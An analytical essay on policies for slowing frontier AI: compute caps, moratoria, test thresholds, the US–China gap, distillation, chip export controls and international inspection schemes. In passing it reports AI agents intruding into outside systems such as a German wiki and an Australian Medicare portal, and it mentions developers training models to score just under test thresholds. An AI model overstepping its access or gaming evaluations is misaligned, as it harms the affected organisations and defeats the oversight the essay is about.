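A business review letter is easier to get but protects companies much less. Companies describe a plan to the Antitrust Division, which says whether it currently intends to sue. During the pandemic the division promised answers within a week. But the letter does not bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the courts, and the division can change its mind. General guidance could help a little too. On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, welcomed the inquiry. Felstead wants the resulting guidelines to explain when courts should judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. Mercatus itself would judge a collaboration by whether it is likely to restrict output or suppress innovation,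 and a pacing agreement would have difficulty passing that test.

Congress could also grant an antitrust exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the joint project, as a pacing agreement would.

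Critics of an exemption suspect that the companies want to form a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". Il Foglio describes a strategy of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden it can bear and then asks the state to impose it on everyone. The suspicion is reasonable, because developers that agreed to train fewer models would save billions of dollars on research and could keep selling their existing models. Congress could limit the exemption to safety tests and the timing of training, require an official to attend the companies' talks and publish the terms, but it could not easily stop the companies from profiting from the delay.

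If Congress can agree on a law, it can order the slowdown itself. Felstead points out that this would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. An order would also cover developers that refuse to join a pact.

### What a government could order

| Measure | Law it needs in the United States | How it could end | Where companies might shift their effort |
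|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | An act of Congress; rationing chips under the Defense Production Act is an untested alternative | The cap rises on a schedule, or an agency lifts it | Better methods, later training, more computing per answer |
| Moratorium on large training runs | An act of Congress | On a fixed date, or when a review process exists | Smaller runs and improvements to existing models |
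| Moratorium on new data centres | An act of Congress for the whole country; states and local governments can refuse sites | Permits resume, though construction then takes time | Existing data centres and sites abroad |
| Stop order after a failed test | An act that gives an agency the power | The developer shows that it has fixed the problem | Models that score just below the limit |
| Public ownership | An act of Congress, with compensation | The state sells or returns the companies | Staff and investors move to companies the state does not own |

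### Capping compute

A cap on the computation used in each training run is simple to state but easy to get round. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ calculations needs 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the cap were set at that level, a developer with 320,000 of these chips could obey it and still train ten different models every three months, then keep the best methods from each. A yearly limit on the whole company's computation would close this gap, but it would also have to cover subsidiaries, partners and chips rented overseas.

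Someone would have to decide how to divide the compute among developers. If every developer got the same budget, the smaller ones would catch up with the leaders, and models of racing suggest that a close race can be more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Budgets proportional to each company's current size would keep the leaders ahead, which critics accuse those companies of wanting.

A strict compute cap would still leave room for progress. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk, argues that improvements made after pretraining could accelerate a lot if AI supplied abundant research labour, even without much more compute for experiments. Developers already have models that do much of this research, so a cap would slow them less now than it would have a few years ago.

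In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved and suggested using this different measure for pacing, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. A government could limit how fast perplexity falls, which would cover gains from better methods as well as from more chips. But the limit would not cover most of what later training adds, including the skills that make an agent dangerous. Nathan Lambert, a guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier at all, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause.

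### Limiting AI's part in AI research

The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed in November would restrict what developers do with a new model, not how they train it. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei would exempt safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This could exempt much of the work the rule is meant to restrict. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher, so a developer could describe much of its ordinary work as safety work.

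Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous models are six generations away. The company's waits would then add at most 84 days, while a legal wait of 90 days would add up to 540 days, or about 18 months. Even those totals assume that the developer can do nothing useful while it waits, but it could keep working with the previous model.

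### Moratoria

The Sanders and Casar bill would impose a moratorium on large training runs until a federal review process exists. After Amodei's November essay, Casar restated the aim, saying "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). A moratorium is easier to enforce than a budget because any run above the limit is illegal, but it is harder to end well. If Congress never funded the review process, the pause would become a permanent ban. A fixed end date would avoid that, but companies could prepare enormous runs to start as soon as the moratorium expired.

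A moratorium on data centres would have more public support. The writer Jasmine Sun told ChinaTalk that anger about data centres had dominated politics in mid-August and had merged with fear of runaway AI by September. Local governments can block a site without waiting for Congress, but developers can then look for another county. Even a national moratorium would leave existing chips running, so it would slow training only as companies outgrew them. It would also limit computing for hospitals, banks and other users.

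### Stopping when a model fails a test

Amodei would rather limit models by ability than by compute. Under his proposal, a regulator would block the training or use of a model that passed a set threshold unless its safety had improved to match. He suggests that an agency such as CAISI set the thresholds but gives no figures.

A stop order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to one model and its descendants. To slow the whole industry, a law would need something like the Alaga and Schuett scheme, in which one developer's failed test also stops similar work elsewhere. This removes a reason to hide bad results, because a developer that reports a danger no longer falls behind its rivals. But a trailing company could stop the leaders by failing a test on purpose, and a careful company would object to waiting while a careless one repaired its model. The regulator would have to show that the danger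 came from a method the developers shared and not from one company's mistake.

Developers could also evade the threshold by training a model to score just under it, or by splitting a dangerous ability between two models that work together. Thezvi notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for compliance with California's law and a separate policy of its own. Companies that treat a legal requirement as paperwork would probably treat a threshold the same way.

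### Public ownership

A government that owned all the leading developers could merge them into one national project and end the domestic race. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in the steel case, a US president would need Congress to authorize this, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. Anthropic alone had a reported valuation above $900 billion in 2026, about a sixth of the federal government's annual revenue.

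Taking control for a limited time would cost less. In December 1917 the US government took over the railways for the war, paid their owners a rent based on earlier profits, and handed them back in March 1920. Nuclear technology is a closer parallel. Congress gave the federal government a monopoly over it in 1946 and opened it to private companies in 1954. Both examples show that public control can end. But a railway changes little in two years, while a national AI project might by then have a single model far ahead of anything the companies it took over could build alone.

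Researchers could also resign and found new companies. The state would need a licensing law to stop them, and that law might make state ownership unnecessary.

A single project would not necessarily go slowly either. The Manhattan Project was a state monopoly, and its managers worked as fast as they could because they feared a German bomb. If the leaders of an American AI project believed, as Trump does, that whoever wins AI wins, they would have the same reason to hurry.

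### Should one country slow down?

The case for a national slowdown depends on what people would do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when thousands signed an open letter calling for one. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous models. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the timing of a slowdown matters as much as its length. A government that imposed one would also have to make sure companies spent the time on safety.

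Häggström argues that the AI industry should stop, not just slow down. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. The comparison is persuasive only if researchers cannot learn from each model how dangerous the next will be. If they can, slowing down gives them more time to react. Evaluators disagree about how much researchers can learn this way, which is a reason to base the pace of development on how good the tests are.

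Some opponents think the evidence justifies only a smaller remedy. Il Foglio objects that Amodei does not explain how he got from an accident on a test range to the capture of the internet within a year. The newspaper would require certified test environments, fast incident reports and full liability for negligent releases. These measures would deal with agents that escape through a badly configured network, but they would do less about a model that a developer deliberately connects to its own systems to speed up research.

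Delay also harms people who need new treatments. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, an 18-month pause would lead to many deaths, and its supporters have to show that it would prevent an even greater loss. Doctors and chemists could still use existing models under a limit on frontier training, so the pause would cause fewer deaths than the forecast implies, though nobody knows how many fewer.

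A pause can also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Suppose a developer's stock of chips doubles every year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. After a two-year ban on larger models, the developer has four times the chips and needs a ninth of the compute, so its first new run could be equivalent to one 36 times as large as its last. Regulators and outside researchers would have had no intermediate models to learn from. Developers have ordered compute years ahead, so many of the chips would arrive even if no one could train on them. A cap that rises in small steps, or a limit on the first runs after a pause, would avoid most of the jump. A moratorium on data centres would reduce the stock of chips but would not slow progress in methods.

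Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because foreign developers would use the delay to catch up. Thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make this objection fairly weak. He asks Amodei whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

Any measure strong enough to stop all private developers would also give the government great power over them. A public project would put the most capable models under the same administration that tried to force Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A moratorium that exempted military work could have a similar result, because only the state would still be advancing. Inaction is also dangerous, because a few executives already control the technology and voters cannot remove them. Congress could reduce the risk from government power by applying the same limits to government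 projects, giving courts and an independent agency a say in each exemption, and making the law expire unless renewed.

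## What can national rules not reach?

If Congress halted every large training run in the United States, Chinese developers could carry on. People who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it, and an American company might look for computing power in a country without such a law. How serious these gaps are depends first on how close foreign developers are to the frontier.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

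Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Government testers found similar gaps in 2026. In May CAISI, the US testing office, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, roughly matched one OpenAI had released the previous December. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

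Testers disagree about whether the gap is widening. CAISI saw it widening in the spring, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

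The smallest estimate of the gap comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which found in October that DeepSeek's newest model scored 3% below Anthropic's on one benchmark (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). A percentage on one test is hard to convert into months, and the gap was much larger on Artificial Analysis's broader index. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and the best American model scored 65 (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

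All these figures compare publicly available models. American developers often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to the estimated American lead.

Most analysts attribute the gap to compute. The Institute for Progress estimates, according to ChinaTalk, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's shortage to US export controls, weaker domestic chips and less capital. Huawei's next AI chip will have half the memory and a small fraction of the speed of Nvidia's.

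China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this cannot make up for its shortage of chips. The shortage has made Chinese companies good at getting more from each chip. But American companies can copy their methods, so those methods narrow the gap less than they otherwise might.

### If the leader slows down

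Suppose the American leader is eight months ahead, measured in months of progress at its normal speed, and a new law halves that speed. If its Chinese rival continues at the leader's old speed, it gains half a month every month and catches up after 16 months. If the rival depends partly on the leader's work and slows to 80% of that speed, it gains only 0.3 months every month and catches up after about 27 months.

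| Rival's speed | Leader's lead after 6 months | Leader's lead after 12 months | Rival catches up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120% | 3.8 months | None | About 11 months |
| 100% | 5 months | 2 months | 16 months |
| 80% | 6.2 months | 4.4 months | About 27 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 8 months | Never |

A slowdown with an end date is much less risky than an open-ended one. If the leader worked at half speed for six months, its lead would shrink by at most three months, unless the rival sped up.

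China might overtake the United States in AI if its own models begin to automate its research, as American models have begun to do. But it might also slow down as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy. Some experts compare China to a water-skier, who can briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The outcome depends on how much China's progress relies on copying American models.

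### How much do Chinese developers copy?

The best-documented form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Frontier developers now use more than half their compute for training by trial and error, in which a model makes many attempts at a hard problem and learns from those that succeed. A company that distills gets the successful attempts without having to run the failed ones. In one experiment, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from a stronger one raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

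Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about Anthropic's early evidence that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages to five companies in five months. On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused Chinese developers in a joint advisory of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models.

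China rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain China's AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Several leading Chinese developers also deny that distillation explains their progress.

The number of messages shows that Chinese companies wanted the data, but not how much it helped them. The Institute for Progress estimates that the American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation halves that lead. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

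Some people who study training methods are more doubtful. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that data from frontier models gives a useful start but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. natolambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Chinese companies could not afford to use the strongest American models as teachers throughout trial-and-error training. Both objections are compatible with a more modest dependence on American models, and the 80% in the example requires no more than that.

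Distillation is also only one way to follow a leader. Followers can cheaply buy training tasks that leading developers paid high prices for a few months earlier, and they learn from American blog posts which methods are worth trying. Cutting off access to Claude would not stop either practice. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had no way to follow American work.

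Better evidence may come soon. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have stepped up their detection of distillation and moved to close a loophole that gave Chinese companies access to their models' reasoning. The loophole was found in August. Anthropic says the new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defences hold and Chinese progress slows in 2027, that will support the higher estimates. But Chinese resellers still offer access to Claude, and customers can see each action Claude takes when it writes software, even if its reasoning is hidden. The United States also tightened its chip controls at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

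At least one Chinese company sees distillation as a weakness. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden its AI division to distill other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought distillation could help a company keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let it get ahead.

### Models that nobody can recall

No government can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whoever developed it, and most of the strongest ones are Chinese.

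Kimi K3 shows how little officials can do about a foreign release. Moonshot put the model online on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. Between those dates, British and American government testers examined it. They reported on 23 July that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)), but neither government could make Moonshot delay publishing the parameters.

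The same tests suggest that the immediate danger is limited. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, on a network with no active defenders. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's software, it never gained full control, whereas the best American models did so about 20 times.

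Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its tendency to refuse, so better safeguards would not solve the problem. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

If a government keeps a dangerous American model off the market, it mainly gains time to prepare. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured a lag of six to seven months in the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Software companies could use those months to find and repair flaws before criminals can download a model that finds them. Unlike a recall, these repairs also protect against models from countries whose governments impose no limits.

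A national ban on open-weight releases might even increase the use of foreign models, because a business that cannot get an open American model can easily switch to a Chinese one. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese models rose from less than 2% of traffic on the model-routing service OpenRouter in late 2024 to roughly 61% among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are developers who choose between models, so the figure overstates Chinese models' share of all AI use.

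### Moving the work abroad

A company can train a model in another country without moving there. Chinese developers have rented restricted chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia and used them over the internet. An American developer could also rent chips abroad to avoid a law that covered only training on American soil.

Congress could write the law to cover American companies wherever their chips are. To escape the law, a developer would have to move its headquarters and ownership abroad, and probably many of its staff. It would also need enough chips and electricity there, which could take years to arrange. The United States could slow the move further by refusing export licences for the chips.

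Researchers would be hard to move as well. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to figures Qian cites. She attributes some of America's appeal to its plentiful compute and its salaries, which are about eight times those in China. A long ban on training would weaken that appeal, because researchers who could not run experiments in America would have more reason to accept an offer from the Gulf or Singapore. Relocation is therefore a weak objection to a testing rule but a more serious one to a moratorium lasting several years.

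### Harm from another country

An accident at a frontier AI developer can harm countries that have no such developers. Parrack lists several intrusions by OpenAI's agents over the summer of 2026. The agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, and in Australia they entered a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a New South Wales parks app. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity.

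Australia could not have inspected those tests beforehand, because they took place abroad. It can investigate afterwards, and its courts can hear claims from the victims. That may make OpenAI more careful, but it would have little effect on a developer with no property or customers in Australia. Even the United States has this problem with a Chinese company that sells nothing to Americans.

### Customers as a source of power

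A state can regulate foreign developers if they want to sell to its people, as the EU does through its AI Act.

National rules can spread abroad if a company finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". Apple, for example, gave its phones the same charging socket everywhere after the EU required it. AI rules would spread unevenly. A developer trains one model for many countries, so a safety test that the EU requires before release also benefits customers in Brazil. But the developer can more easily limit labels on AI-generated pictures to the countries that require them.

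A company can also avoid a country's rules by staying out of its market. In 2024 Meta withheld an image-capable version of its Llama model from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. A government's threat to close its market is strongest against a company that already earns a lot there.

China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. The EU can fine a company that size up to €15 million, which is more than a seventh of that revenue and would be painful if the Commission could collect it. But Z.ai could give up its European customers, and Europeans could still download its models.

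### Control of chips and cloud services

Even a developer that gives its models away needs chips to train them. Nvidia, a US company, designs the best ones, so the United States can influence foreign developers by deciding who may buy or rent its chips.

American policy on chip exports to China changed direction twice in a year. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then. China was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s there.

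If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added substantially to China's compute. The H200 is closely related to the H100, and at the H100's speed, 880,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in just over three days. However, the companies would have split the chips among themselves and used many of them to serve customers.

The controls had a serious gap because Chinese developers that could not import chips could rent them in foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict such rentals. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. It is too early to credit the rule with any lasting effect, since a model can be late for many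 reasons.

Smugglers also get around export controls. Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents worked on the case for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.

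By then leaders of both parties wanted chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act, one of four bills whose provisions lawmakers were considering, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. That would stop a president from reopening sales, as Trump did with the H200, but also from offering to reopen them in exchange for something. The Chip Security Act, another of the four, is meant to help the government find out where exported chips end up. Nvidia has said it will make some foreign cloud providers verify the location of its chips.

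Graylin and Rosenwasser think the chip controls have backfired. They wrote in July that the gap between the United States and China had narrowed over three years of controls, because China responded by building a cheaper industry of its own. DeepSeek is now adapting its software to Huawei's chips. But the narrowing does not prove that the controls failed, since Chinese companies were also distilling American models and renting American chips at the time. The controls can slow Chinese developers for several years and still speed up the arrival of good Chinese chips, after which the United States would have less influence.

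### Do domestic rules hand the race to China?

David Sacks has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts." If he is right, a rule's effect on the race depends on how many months of delay it causes.

Most of the duties in the American bills would shorten America's lead over China very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing for dangerous abilities as relatively cheap. A developer can do much of this while it prepares a release. A single three-month halt would have a larger effect, cutting an eight-month lead to five months if China kept up its pace. A halt before every new model could eventually use up the whole lead.

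The effect of a delay also depends on whether it applies to development or only to release. If American companies kept improving their models but released them six months later, ChinaTalk expects the real gap with Chinese developers to stay about the same or even widen, because those developers would have to wait longer for new models to copy. But the delay would not slow the race among the American companies, which would keep developing models internally. Limits on compute or on automated research would slow that race, and ChinaTalk thinks they would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

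Parrack argues that an advantage in compute matters more than a lead of a few months, and lasts longer. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast once the two had equally good models. It could then match the Chinese pace with part of its compute and use the rest for safety. He adds that haste can also cause delays, since accidents and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

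China could weaken this advantage by pooling its chips. If the United States had nine units of compute divided equally among four companies, each would still have 2.25 units, against one for a single Chinese project. Theft is a greater threat, because a spy who copied a model's parameters could erase an eight-month lead overnight. Parrack, citing a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, warns that American developers are not on course to keep out a determined state. A slower pace would give developers time to improve their security.

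On this evidence, testing and disclosure rules would not make the United States lose the race to China, and it could probably slow down for about six months without losing. Slowing down for several years would be a gamble that China stays dependent and that chip controls, which have leaked before, hold. Amodei accepts a similar limit, warning in a passage of his September essay that Qian quotes that a slowdown longer than the American lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead making its models safe.

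On a trip to Washington, Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, and none of the people who wanted to widen it before slowing down had a clear answer. Without a number, officials can keep saying the lead is too small to slow down, whether it is six months or two years.

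## What would an international agreement add?

A government that slows its own AI companies has to guess whether foreign governments will use the delay to catch up. An international agreement can give it some evidence. US officials might accept a slower pace if they could see Chinese developers keeping to it too, and the Chinese government would want the same assurance about American developers.

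The game between two companies also describes two countries, except that no regulator can fine a country that rushes. Suppose the game lasts ten months and the gains arrive evenly, so that two careful countries end up with 6 each. A country that rushes in secret gains at a rate that would give it 8 over the full ten months, until the other finds out and rushes too, which cuts both to a rate that would give them 3. If discovery takes four months, the cheat ends up with 5, less than the 6 it would have got by keeping its promise. If discovery takes seven months, the cheat gets 6.5. Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off if it is discovered within six months, even though nobody fines it. This no longer holds if a few months of secret work create a lead that the other country can never close. Some developers hope to gain such a lead by automating research.

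An agreement binds governments, which must still control their own companies. Each government needs laws to license training runs, inspectors to visit data centres and courts to punish violations. Under existing law, a US president who promised China a halt could not be sure of delivering it. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### How nuclear safeguards divide the work

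Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The national government licenses nuclear plants, counts the material in them and reports the totals. The agency's inspectors then take their own measurements and compare them with the reports. Hans Blix, who ran the agency from 1981 to 1997, likened this to the inspection of lifts. He thought a sign saying that the owner had inspected the lift would be less convincing than one from an outside inspector, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023).

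Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared and found the accounts in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme at undeclared sites. The agency then began to consider intelligence from member states, which it checked for itself and showed to only a few staff. Since 1997 it has also asked countries to accept a protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

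In North Korea, the inspectors did find discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium in 1992, and the agency reported them to the UN Security Council the next year. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can refer a violation to the Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response.

An AI inspectorate would face both problems and a harder political one. The nuclear treaty exempts the United States and China from the inspections it requires of countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI inspectorate would have to inspect those two countries first.

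### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. It would write minimum standards and audit whether each country had passed the necessary laws and was enforcing them. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

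The standards might require each country to license training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. With 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a run of that size takes about a month. A licensed data centre would have to turn away unlicensed customers, so a developer could not avoid licensing simply by renting chips. Small countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them.

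A country that kept trading with uncertified countries could lose its own certificate. This addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that every country would like the others to bear the cost of imposing them. But if one large market left, others could follow one after another.

The design comes partly from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground an aircraft, which is left to national regulators. In the United States, the FAA can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short of the international standards. Accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Much of this improvement is due to better aircraft, but the record at least shows that the arrangement can last.

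A regulator can see where an aircraft comes from and turn it away, but customs officers cannot see which AI model helped to design a machine part. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Import bans would work better against AI services that companies sell openly, and export bans on chips would work better still, because chips are physical goods.

The United States and China matter most in the race and are also the hardest to exclude, since few other countries could do without American software or Chinese goods. The record in aviation is somewhat encouraging, because other regulators were willing to go against the American one when the danger was plain. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first and Europe followed, both before the FAA acted.

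Powerful countries also want different things from AI rules. The Security Council's permanent members all want to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, but they compete with one another in AI. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for the most advanced AI countries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Trager, Kreps and Harack say in a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major players could start without the rest. Common standards are still some way off. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions regulate similar subjects in very different ways. Seventeen of them define which models their rules cover, but only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold.

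Inspectors might also pass a company's secrets to their own governments. The proposal guards against this by letting each country inspect its own developers, so the international organisation checks only each country's regulator. But the United States would then have to trust a Chinese regulator's account of Chinese developers, which the agreement was supposed to make unnecessary. The proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, so a government could move a forbidden project into a military laboratory.

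### A halt under inspection

Under certification, companies could keep training large models if they had a licence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would forbid this training, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft is more detailed than *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

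The United States and China would lead the coalition through a joint council that could admit other countries. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without supervision. Larger groups of chips would have to be in monitored data centres.

| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² calculations | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
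| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval, under monitoring and with permitted methods | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden | More than 5 years |

The ban would start at a hundredth of California's threshold for training compute. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

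The draft also forbids research that would make general AI models more capable. This is its most contentious part, and it is there because better methods would weaken the limit on chips. If they keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. A single discovery can also cut the compute needed sharply. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of progress at that rate.

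Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments could interview them, protect informants and use intelligence services to look for secret projects. A state that tracked researchers this closely could abuse the power. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That answer is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence soon, but the surveillance would begin as soon as the agreement took effect.

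Another objection is that a shorter pause might be enough, because AI could help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve it and stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough to rely on. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last longer if alignment proved hard.

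The draft limits training, and it was meant to take effect before any model could substantially automate AI research. Since 2025, models have begun to do part of their developers' research. An agreement would now have to govern how developers use the models they already have, because developers could otherwise use those models to look for forbidden methods. Scher and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and wrote that controls on the use of models would need more invasive measures.

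The MIRI group admits that neither government wants such a halt. It proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions later.

### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that powerful states can restrain one another by threatening sabotage. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

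Sabotage could begin with a covert cyberattack and, in the extreme case, escalate to missile strikes on data centres. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. A government that expected an attack would have reason to restrain its own companies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the simplest version of this deterrence needs no new treaty, though more stable versions would include verification.

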